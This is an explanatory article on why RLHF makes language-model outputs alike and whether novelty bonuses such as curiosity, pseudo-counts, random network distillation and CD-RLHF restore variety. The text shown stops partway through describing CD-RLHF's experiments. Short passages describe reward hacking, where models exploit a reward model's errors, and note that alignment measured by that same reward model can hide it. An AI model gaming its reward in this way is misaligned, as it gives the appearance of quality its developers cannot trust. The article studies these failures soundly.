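# Novelty bonuses in RLHF: can they keep a model's answers varied without making it less aligned?

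## How RLHF works and why its outputs grow alike

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Developers collect human choices between pairs of answers, train a second network to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second network. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT and Anthropic for Claude. As a side effect, the answers become more alike. Someone who asks such a model for a joke ten times may well get only two or three different jokes. Several research groups have tried to keep the answers varied by adding a *novelty bonus*, an extra reward for output that is unfamiliar or unlike other outputs. Whether a bonus can do this without making the answers worse depends first on what makes them alike.

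### The three stages

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes by sampling one token at a time. After pretraining on a large body of text, it can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first stage, trains it further on prompts paired with good answers. Developers keep a frozen copy of the resulting SFT model as the *reference model* for the rest of training.

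In the second stage the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt and a human labeller picks the better one. Developers then train a *reward model*, a network that gives any answer a single score. The usual link between scores and choices, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues set out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), is the Bradley–Terry model. Under it, the probability that a labeller prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

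$$p(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}}$$

where $r$ is the score. A lead of one point corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons, a lead of three points to about 95%. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

The third stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO also trains a *value function*, which estimates how much reward to expect given the text written so far. It raises the probability of tokens that lead to more reward than the estimate and lowers the probability of those that lead to less, but limits how much any one update can gain by changing these probabilities.

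Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value function. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average, so training makes an answer more likely only if it scores above that average. Developers often use GRPO with *verifiable rewards*, which replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Results from training with verifiable rewards may not hold for training on human preferences.

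### What the training aims at

In RLHF the reward model's score is only part of the reward. The full objective, for a model $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ an answer. The second term is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. In practice, training subtracts β times the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from each answer's score, so an answer that has become ten times likelier than it was under the reference model loses 2.3β. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is there to keep the model near the kind of text on which the reward model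 is accurate and to stop it from collapsing onto single high-reward answers.

This objective has an exact solution. For any one prompt, with $x$ left out to keep the notation short, it is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{\,r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

with $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A little algebra shows why. The objective equals $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$; the first part does not depend on the model, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

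The exponential concentrates probability on a few answers. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, their odds at the optimum are $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap between their scores. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) set β to 0.05, following earlier work. At that value, a gap of 0.1, which under Bradley–Terry means that labellers prefer the better answer 52.5% of the time, gives odds of about 7 to 1. A gap of 0.5, a 62% preference, gives odds of about 22,000 to 1, so a modest preference among labellers can produce a model that almost never writes the other answer.

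The KL penalty rules out total collapse but leaves plenty of room for near-collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer with some probability under the reference model keeps some at the optimum. But a person who reads ten answers is very unlikely to see one with a probability of one in 22,000. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward, and the KL term only counteracts that pressure. This is compatible with the 2025 proof, which rules out only total collapse.

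The formula also suggests that a larger β should bring back variety, since it holds the model closer to the reference. When Kirk and colleagues increased β, performance fell, as expected, but so did the variety among answers to a single prompt. The optimum therefore doesn't fully predict the result of a finite training run.

### Raters prefer typical text

If two answers have the same score, the exponential factors cancel and the answers keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. So if many jokes about coffee are equally good, the optimum should preserve the SFT model's spread of jokes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that this rarely happens, because human raters favour familiar text even when it is no better. The paper models the learned reward as the answer's true usefulness plus α times the log-probability of the answer under a base model,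 where α measures how strongly raters prefer typical text.

The estimates of α come from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that were rated equally correct, the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

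Put into the formula for the optimum, such a bias raises the reference probabilities to a power:

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; e^{\,u(y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

Here $u(y)$ is the answer's true usefulness. If the power $1+\alpha/\beta$ is 3, two equally useful answers with odds of 2 to 1 under the reference model end up at 8 to 1. Training always favours the more typical of two equally useful answers, and even a perfect optimiser would do the same, because the bias is in the data. One weakness is that correctness stands in for usefulness, though it is only part of what makes an answer good. Predictable prose may also be clearer, in which case some of α reflects sound judgement by the raters.

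Disagreement among people adds to the problem, since a single score cannot show that half the readers love an answer and half do not. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 31,250 human judgements on answers to open-ended questions, with 25 people judging each example. Reward models matched the human ratings less well when answers were similar in overall quality but people's tastes diverged.

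### Reward hacking, and what "alignment" means in these papers

The exponential does not distinguish real quality from the reward model's mistakes, so if the reward model overrates a certain tone or layout, training shifts probability towards it. Getting a high measured reward without the quality that the designers wanted to measure is called *reward hacking*, and it can make outputs more alike. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues) describes image generators that converge on a single style or on overexposed pictures because those score well, and classes this as a form of reward hacking. Outputs can also grow alike without reward hacking, since the optimum for a perfectly accurate reward concentrates probability as well.

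In AI safety, "alignment" usually covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In most papers on novelty bonuses it means a reward model's score, which is much narrower. Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) brought a curiosity-based bonus into RLHF in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They measured what they called alignment quality with the same reward model that PPO trained against, so a language model that had learned to exploit that reward model would look well aligned. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4 as a simulated human judge, which is more independent but still measures preference, not honesty or harm.

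### How researchers measure variety

Most studies sample several answers to one prompt and compute one or more of four measures. Some measures compare wording (*lexical diversity*), and others compare meaning (*semantic diversity*). For example, "The film was too long" and "That movie dragged on" have no words in common but mean nearly the same thing.

| Measure | How researchers compute it | Value for the two sentences | More variety means |
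|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | Different word sequences of length *n* divided by all such sequences, usually averaged over *n* = 1 to 5 | 1, as no word recurs | a higher value |
| EAD (expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams) | Different sequences divided by the number to expect from random draws on the vocabulary | about 1 | a higher value |
| SelfBLEU | Overlap in wording between each answer and the others | 0 | a lower value |
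| Sentence-embedding similarity | Average cosine similarity between vectors that a network such as Sentence-BERT assigns to the answers | high, as the meaning is nearly the same | a lower value |

The three lexical measures treat the pair as fully varied, though a reader learns nothing from the second sentence. Changing the second sentence to "The film was too short." leaves only 6 distinct words out of 10, even though it reverses the verdict on the film. EAD corrects for length, because long texts repeat words, which lowers the plain ratio and makes short answers look more varied. Embedding scores are often misread because papers report them in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues report similarity, while Kirk and colleagues report one minus similarity, so that a higher number means more variety. Kirk and colleagues also add a logical measure, in which another network counts how often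 sentences from different answers contradict or entail one another.

### How much variety goes missing

In a 2024 ICLR paper, Kirk and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how RLHF affects diversity. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the SFT model's on both familiar and unfamiliar material, but the RLHF model's summaries of the same post had much lower EAD and embedding diversity. The loss was smaller across summaries of different posts. The logical measure showed no meaningful difference. Initial tests on instruction following didn't either, which Kirk and colleagues suspect is because the measures were designed for short texts.

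Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer models before adding any bonus. For Gemma-2B on the same summarisation task, RLHF cut distinct n-grams from 0.40 to 0.21 and EAD from 0.84 to 0.73. SelfBLEU rose from 0.13 to 0.34 and embedding similarity from 0.54 to 0.70, while the reward model's score rose from −0.52 to 0.90. RLHF also made the same model's instruction-following answers more alike, more in meaning (embedding similarity rose from 0.68 to 0.77) than in wording (distinct n-grams fell from 0.19 to 0.17).

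Commercial models show something similar, although nobody outside the companies can compare them before and after RLHF. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 1,100 prompts that invite different answers. It sampled ten answers per prompt from each model and counted how many differed enough that a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing another. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76. Small models often gave more varied answers than large ones. Gemma 2 averaged 5.66 with 2 billion parameters and 3.03 with 27 billion. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had the highest average, 6.74, but scored only 2.81 out of 10 on a combined measure of novelty and quality, compared with 4.63 for the small Gemma.

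Zhang and colleagues did the counting with a classifier trained on human judgements, because word-overlap and embedding measures disagreed with their annotators. They cite a 2021 study by Tevet and Berant as evidence that such measures often match human judgement poorly, while Kirk and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that their own measures match it well.

In the largest and most disputed survey, Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended questions, drawing 50 answers to each. In 79% of cases the average similarity among one model's answers exceeded 0.8, and answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same question resemble each other. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different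 ideas also exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original data did so two to three times as often, so the objection explains only part of the similarity, but without human answers for comparison nobody can say how unusual the models are. The critics' own data also show little variety in 15 recent models, which compared time to a river in 80.5% of 750 responses when asked for a metaphor about it.

A simpler test, which needs no embeddings, is to prompt a model for a uniform random choice among options. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models give the same option in more than 94% of such calls, even though they can still describe the right distribution. Zhang, Yu and colleagues exploit a similar gap between describing and sampling. They ask for five answers with their probabilities instead of one answer, which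 raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Much of the variety evidently remains in the model after training but doesn't appear under ordinary prompts.

### Which stage loses it

A novelty bonus applied during reinforcement learning can most directly prevent the diversity losses that occur at that stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after every stage. The Think line learned to write out its reasoning, the Instruct line learned to answer directly, and the RL-Zero line went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Between SFT and reinforcement learning, Think and Instruct also went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The figures below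 show the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | single stage | 93% |

SFT caused most of the loss of diversity, and reinforcement learning caused hardly any. However, the reinforcement learning here used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, so these numbers do not measure the effect of a reward model. The method in the table closest to RLHF is DPO, which pursues the same preference objective, and it lowered the Instruct line's diversity by 23 points. The outputs also grew more alike in meaning. On story writing, the Think line's EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so a study using only EAD would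 have reported a large gain in variety.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the drop in diversity remained when they counted only correct answers. The figure was 83% on IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions, and 38% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. A bonus that restored the base model's full range of programs on MBPP would therefore mostly restore incorrect ones.

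## How novelty bonuses work in exploration research

Researchers developed novelty bonuses for tasks that almost never give a reward, not for making outputs varied. When rewards are that rare, the *agent*, the program that reinforcement learning trains, has almost nothing to learn from.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tested an agent on a task with rare rewards, set in a maze from the video game Doom. The agent chooses among four actions at each step and earns a reward of 1 if it finds a vest within 2,100 steps and 0 otherwise. The best route from the farthest room takes about 350 steps, so an agent that starts there and moves at random hardly ever reaches the vest. If every attempt earns 0, no action does better than expected, and training has nothing to reinforce.

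The best-known test of exploration is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. An agent that chooses actions at random leaves the first room only once every few million steps (Burda, Edwards et al., *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, 2018).

A novelty bonus gives the agent something to learn from in the meantime. At each step $t$ the agent receives

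$$r_t = e_t + i_t$$

where $e_t$ is the extrinsic reward and $i_t$ is the bonus, usually multiplied by a weight. Once the agent knows the first room well, it earns more by leaving, and it may come across the real reward on the way. The four families of bonus below differ in how they measure unfamiliarity.

### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on $N(s)$, the number of times the agent has visited a state $s$, such as a position in a maze:

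$$i(s) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

The weight β here is unrelated to the β in the KL penalty. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The theory of reward shaping addresses whether a bonus that fades like this changes the agent's final behaviour.

The bonus uses a square root because an estimate based on $N$ noisy observations has a typical error proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The bonus is therefore largest where the agent knows least. A bonus of $1/N$ would fall to 0.01 by the hundredth visit. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus shrinking that fast can guarantee near-optimal exploration.

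Plain counting fails on video images, because an agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice and almost every count is zero. Bellemare and colleagues replaced it with a *pseudo-count*, which also gives credit for similar screens. They train a density model, which estimates how probable each screen is given all the screens so far. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it and $\rho'$ the probability straight afterwards. If the model simply counted, these would be $N/n$ and $(N+1)/(n+1)$, with $n$ the total number of screens. Solving the two equations for $N$ gives the pseudo-count:

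$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

Suppose the model gives a screen a probability of 1%. If training on that screen once raises the probability to 1.2%, the model had little left to learn about it, and the pseudo-count is about 4.9. If the probability rises to 5% instead, the pseudo-count is only about 0.24. With the bonus Bellemare and colleagues used, $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}$, the agent receives about 0.02 in the first case and 0.10 in the second.

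Most earlier agents had scored close to zero in Montezuma's Revenge. An agent with the pseudo-count bonus learned to get through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run reached 6,600 points.

### Rewarding prediction errors

Pathak and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by the error of a *forward model*, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and the agent's action. In familiar places, the model's predictions are accurate, so the bonus is small.

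Predicting every pixel would work badly. Nobody can predict where each leaf on a tree will be when the wind blows, so the error would stay high even though the leaves make no difference to the agent. Pathak and colleagues therefore predict a list of learned features, written $\phi(s)$, in three steps:

1. An *inverse model* receives the features of two consecutive states and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training on this task leads the features to record what the agent's actions affect, and gives them no reason to record the leaves.
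2. The forward model predicts the features of the next state from the current features and the action.
3. The agent receives a bonus proportional to the squared error of that prediction.

$$i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\bigl\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\bigr\|^2$$

Here $\hat\phi$ is the prediction and η sets the size of the bonus.

When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, it always learned to get there with the bonus and never without it. From 350 steps away, it succeeded in 66% of runs with the bonus and in none without it. Pathak and colleagues ran each method three times, so 66% probably means two runs out of three. As a check, they replaced the bonus with random numbers, and no agent reached the vest, so extra reward does not help unless it depends on something about the maze.

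They then trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with the bonus as its only reward. It crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, possibly because dying early meant seeing only a small part of the game. It could not get past a pit that takes 15 to 20 precise key presses to cross.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) repeated this kind of experiment in 54 environments. Agents trained only on prediction error outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, though in a few games they did worse. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at guiding players through a task, so novelty and reward tend to occur together. The two need not occur together when a reward model scores text.

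### Predicting a random network

In *random network distillation* (RND), Burda and colleagues dropped the forward model and chose an easier quantity to predict. They give a *target network* random weights and never train it. It turns each screen $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$ with no particular meaning. A second network, the *predictor*, learns to reproduce those numbers for the screens that the agent sees, and its error is the bonus:

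$$i(x) = \bigl\|\hat f(x) - f(x)\bigr\|^2$$

This works because neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data. Burda and colleagues checked this by training a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with images of one other digit. The more examples of the other digit they included, the smaller the predictor's error on new images of that digit.

The table gives mean final scores in three Atari games with rare rewards. All three agents used PPO.

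| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Venture | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2,497 | 0 | 105 |
| Forward-prediction bonus | 400 | 1,712 | 33 |
| RND bonus | 8,152 | 1,859 | 8,666 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 1,188 | 69,571 |

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" describes RND as the first known method to beat the average human score in Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The best RND agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. But the bonus made little difference in Solaris, and in Pitfall! no agent found any positive reward.

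The agent also had trouble with plans whose reward comes late. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key opens only one door. To finish, the agent had to save two keys for the last two doors and give up the immediate reward for opening nearer ones, which it rarely did.

Once the agent had collected the rewards it could get reliably, it often began jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous states stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach. A novelty bonus rewards whatever is rare, including states that are rare because they are dangerous.

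### Comparing a language model's hidden states

The most recent of the four families needs no extra network. At every token, a language model computes a long vector, its *hidden state*, from which it derives the probabilities of the next token. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) averages the last-layer hidden states over all the tokens of an answer and compresses the result to a vector $h$ of 512 numbers. If the model represents two answers similarly, their vectors point in similar directions.

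The *elliptical bonus* measures how far $h$ points in a direction that the other vectors $h_1, h_2, \dots$ have not covered:

$$i(h) = h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^{\top}$$

The matrix Σ records how much the vectors have covered each direction, and the positive constant λ keeps the inverse well defined. If $N$ vectors of length 1 point in the same direction as $h$ and all the others are at right angles to it, the formula reduces to $1/(\lambda+N)$, so the bonus then depends on a count of similar answers.

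Tuyls and colleagues use the bonus in GRPO training by building Σ from the group of answers to one prompt, including the answer they are scoring. If λ is small, an answer unlike all the others gets a bonus of almost 1, while four near-identical answers get about 0.25 each. They add a multiple of this bonus to a verifiable reward of 0 or 1 for correctness.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, this model did as well with 80 answers per problem as a model trained with GRPO alone did with 256. The experiment did not involve human preferences.

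Tuyls and colleagues also used the bonus without any training, to pick a varied subset from a large pool of answers. This helped strong models but sometimes hurt weak ones. It also did not help when they sampled the pool at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable. They suspect that incoherent text looks novel in the hidden states but is no more likely to contain a correct answer.

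### The noisy TV problem

A novelty bonus should shrink as the agent gains experience, but some prediction errors never shrink. Suppose a network must predict tosses of a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. Its best guess is always 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. Researchers call this the *noisy TV* problem, because an agent rewarded for prediction errors can collect reward forever by watching a television that shows static.

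In their paper on RND, Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error:

- The predictor has seen too few similar examples.
- The outcome is random.
- The predictor lacks the information or capacity it needs.
- Training has failed to find the best predictor.

Only the shortage of examples is a sign of novelty, but the bonus pays for all four.

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues built the thought experiment in a 3D maze where the agent could change the picture on a television. According to *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018), the agent stopped moving and learned to switch channels forever.

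Pathak and colleagues' features protect against static that the agent cannot control. When white noise covered 40% of its view, the agent still reached the vest every time, while a version that predicted pixels did much worse. A television that the agent controls with a remote is harder to filter out. The change of picture shows which action the agent took, so training the inverse model probably leads the features to record the picture.

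The forward-prediction agent's score of 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge has a similar cause. In these experiments the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near the edge of a room the agent could not predict whether one more step would take it across. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, where its prediction error stayed high.

RND should avoid the problem, since the target network always gives the same output for the same screen. But every frame of static is a new image, and the predictor can make a large error on it even though a right answer exists. Later tests found that RND is not immune:

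- In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carries a television through a maze and can switch it on at any time. The highest RND bonuses came from watching it.
- *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) tested several kinds of noise in a small maze. RND coped with some of them but did badly when the agent's own actions triggered the noise.
- *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) found a milder effect. An agent with RND spent two to four times as long in a noisy room as an agent trained with a rival method, but its success rate fell by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the rival.

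One remedy is to reward the agent for improving its predictions, because watching static never improves them. Burda and colleagues thought such methods required too much computation to use at scale. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) instead estimates the part of the prediction error that learning can't remove and leaves it out of the bonus. With this change, a television that the agent could switch on had almost no effect on its exploration, while an agent with the ordinary prediction-error bonus visited far fewer states.

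### An alarm that the agent does not check

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) rule out imperfect predictors and imperfect training as explanations for these failures. They work out mathematically what an agent would do if it maximised its bonus perfectly in a very simple environment.

The environment is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent permanently chooses *inspection* or *play*. If it chooses inspection, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns off its display. If it chooses play, the display stays on and responds to button presses with partly random symbols, but the machine doesn't reveal whether the alarm will ring. The agent can hear the alarm either way. It already knows the rule that generates the symbols, so it can't learn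 anything from the display.

Inspecting gives the agent strictly more information than playing. After inspecting, the agent could imitate the display's output by tossing coins, but it cannot learn the answer by playing, because the alarm might still ring after any period of silence.

Viteri and colleagues first give the agent a count-based bonus of $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ for a symbol that has already appeared $N$ times. After inspection, almost every observation is a zero, so the bonus soon becomes small. Play spreads the observations over four symbols, which keeps each count lower. By a rough calculation, the bonus over 64 steps totals about 23 for play and at most a little over 16 for inspection. They prove that an agent that maximises this bonus skips inspection for every horizon of 64 steps or more.

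They then reward surprise, measured as $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the probability the agent had assigned to what it observed. The opening moves each give two bits of surprise on average. After that, the active display gives one more bit each time it shows a symbol, while the dark display gives none. If future rewards count for even slightly less than present ones, the best policy again skips inspection.

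An agent does choose inspection if its bonus depends on *information gain*, the change in its beliefs about which alarm it has, and if later rewards are discounted. The random symbols do not change those beliefs, so they earn nothing. Without discounting, inspecting and waiting earn the same two bits in total, because an agent that waits also becomes nearly certain eventually.

Viteri and colleagues designed this environment to expose the weakness, and their proofs concern perfect maximisers. A real agent might try inspection during training and learn from it. But the example shows that better optimisation alone would not fix these bonuses, since the agent that skips inspection is already optimal.

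### Exploring during training is different from varied output

In the game experiments, novelty is relative to what the agent has encountered during training. The finished agent doesn't need to behave in varied ways. The bonus has worked if the agent searches 22 rooms during training and then plays the same good route every time. But someone who wants ten different jokes needs one finished model to give varied answers to the same prompt.

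Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, call these *historical exploration* and *batch exploration*, and they test a bonus for each on mathematics with verifiable rewards. The historical bonus is

$$i(x,a) = \min\left\{1, \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

where $N(x,a)$ counts how often the model has given the final answer $a$ to question $x$ during training. Counting is practical here because the models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average, even in large samples. The batch method ignores the past and penalises answers that repeat within the latest group.

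Historical exploration doesn't guarantee batch exploration, or the reverse. A model could give only answer A for the first hundred updates, only B for the next hundred and then only C, so that its answers changed over training but were uniform at any given time. Another model could give the same ten answers in every group, which would be varied output without any new discovery. According to Song and colleagues, historical exploration improves the accuracy of single answers, while batch exploration improves pass@k.

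The plain historical bonus helped models solve more of the training questions but did not consistently improve results on new ones. Song and colleagues suspect that it encouraged models to repeat wrong answers too often. In games with random outcomes, an agent can learn something from visiting a state a second time. But checking a mathematical answer always gives the same result, so in principle a model gains nothing from trying a wrong answer again.

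Counts, forward models and RND predictors all retain information from earlier training. Tuyls and colleagues reset Σ for every batch, so their bonus compares an answer only with others in the same batch. This makes it closer to the measures of variety that RLHF studies report, but it doesn't discourage the model from repeating answers from earlier batches.

RLHF also rarely has the problem that exploration bonuses were made to solve. On a very hard mathematics problem, every answer in a group may be wrong, which leaves GRPO with no differences to learn from, much like the agent in the Doom maze. But a reward model nearly always scores some answers higher than others. The main reason to use a novelty bonus in RLHF is therefore the variety it adds.

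### In text, the randomness comes from the model

An agent playing a game may not be able to predict what pressing a button will do, but in text generation the chosen token determines the next state. In the formal description of RLHF in *From r to Q* (2024), the state is all the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token added. *Hista and Numca* (2026) likewise gives the next state a probability of 1 once the model has chosen a token, and places the whole reward at the end of the answer.

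A forward model that receives both the text and the chosen token has nothing random left to predict, because adding "cat" to "The black" always gives "The black cat". Any remaining error comes from the limits of the predictor or its training. The environment of a language model writing on its own therefore contains nothing like the noisy television.

The model samples each token at random from its own probabilities, so a predictor that receives only the text so far has to guess which token was chosen. If the model is equally likely to write "black" or "white", even the best predictor will be wrong half the time, however long it trains. A bonus for such errors would reward the model for spreading its probabilities more evenly, whether or not the tokens that become more likely make sense. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues likewise explain that an agent that is itself the source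 of randomness can earn the bonus without making progress. The curiosity bonus that Sun and colleagues brought into RLHF is also a prediction error, so whether it has this weakness depends on whether its predictor receives the chosen token.

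## First view: a novelty bonus adds variety at no cost to alignment

RLHF can make one answer far more likely than another that people like almost as much. A small reward for novelty might therefore bring back the second answer without making the model noticeably worse. Sun and colleagues at Baidu argue for this view with a method called curiosity-driven RLHF (CD-RLHF), which they presented at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2025. They claim that it produces more varied answers than RLHF, with comparable alignment quality.

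The formula for the optimum shows how little a bonus could reduce alignment. In the earlier example with β at 0.05, a gap of 0.1 between two scores made the better answer about seven times likelier. Giving the other answer a bonus of 0.1 makes the two equally likely and lowers the average score by about 0.04. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that scores 0.04 higher wins 51% of comparisons, so labellers would hardly notice the drop.

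The argument depends on the second answer being nearly as good as the first. If its score were one point lower, it would need a bonus of 1 to become as likely as the first, and the average score would fall by half a point. A novelty bonus doesn't measure quality, so CD-RLHF relies on the reward model to penalize bad novel answers by more than the bonus they receive.

### How CD-RLHF rewards a single token

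Suppose the model is writing a film review and has got as far as "The ending was". The most probable next token is "sad", but the model samples "abrupt". CD-RLHF calculates a raw bonus for "abrupt" as follows:

1. The frozen reference model processes "The ending was". A small two-layer network, the *encoder*, turns the last-layer hidden state into a list of features, $\phi(s_t)$.
2. The language model in training supplies its embedding of "abrupt", the vector it uses to represent that token.
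3. A second two-layer network, the *forward model*, combines the features with the embedding and predicts the features of the longer text.
4. The reference model and the encoder process "The ending was abrupt" to give the actual features, $\phi(s_{t+1})$.
5. The raw bonus is half the distance between the predicted and the actual features.

If the model had sampled "sad", the raw bonus would be zero, because CD-RLHF pays nothing for the most probable token:

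$$i_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_t \text{ is the most probable token} \\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\bigr\| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under this rule, about 20% of tokens get a bonus. Sun and colleagues reason that a position with only one plausible next token offers little to explore.

The forward model receives the chosen token, so in this respect CD-RLHF avoids the noisy TV problem. But the bonus is zero whenever the language model chooses its most probable token, which makes the bonus depend on that model's own sampling again.

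The encoder and the forward model learn separately from the language model by reducing the squared prediction error, so the bonus should shrink as similar passages recur. The design comes from Pathak and colleagues' curiosity module but leaves out the inverse model, which trained the encoder to capture what the agent's actions affect. Without the inverse model, the encoder could in principle reduce the error by giving every text the same features.

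The raw bonuses are much larger than the reward model's scores, so CD-RLHF rescales them in a step called *whitening*. It subtracts the mean bonus and, in the published formula, divides by the variance (whitening usually divides by the standard deviation). Suppose a fifth of the tokens, including "abrupt", have a raw bonus of 2.5 and the rest have none. The mean is then 0.5 and the variance is 1, so whitening changes the bonus for "abrupt" to 2 and the bonus for a token that had none to −0.5.

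CD-RLHF then multiplies the result by a weight η and adds it to the extrinsic reward. The extrinsic reward consists of the KL penalty at each token and, at the last token, the reward model's score for the whole answer. Sun and colleagues set η between 0.04 and 0.08, depending on the model and task. With η at 0.04, the reward for "abrupt" rises by 0.08, and the reward for a token without a raw bonus falls by 0.02.

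PPO uses these rewards to update the language model. It credits each token with its own reward and the rewards that come after it, so "abrupt" can also become more likely because it tends to lead to other unusual tokens. After each update of the language model and its value function, CD-RLHF trains the encoder and the forward model on the new text.

### The experiments

Sun and colleagues tested CD-RLHF on Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion. They trained each model on two tasks. For TL;DR, the Reddit summarisation task, they used about 93,000 pairs of summaries that people had compared. For UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, they used about 61,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had rated, so only the TL;DR results come from training on human preferences. In both tasks, they used 20% of the data for supervised fine-tuning,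 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning.

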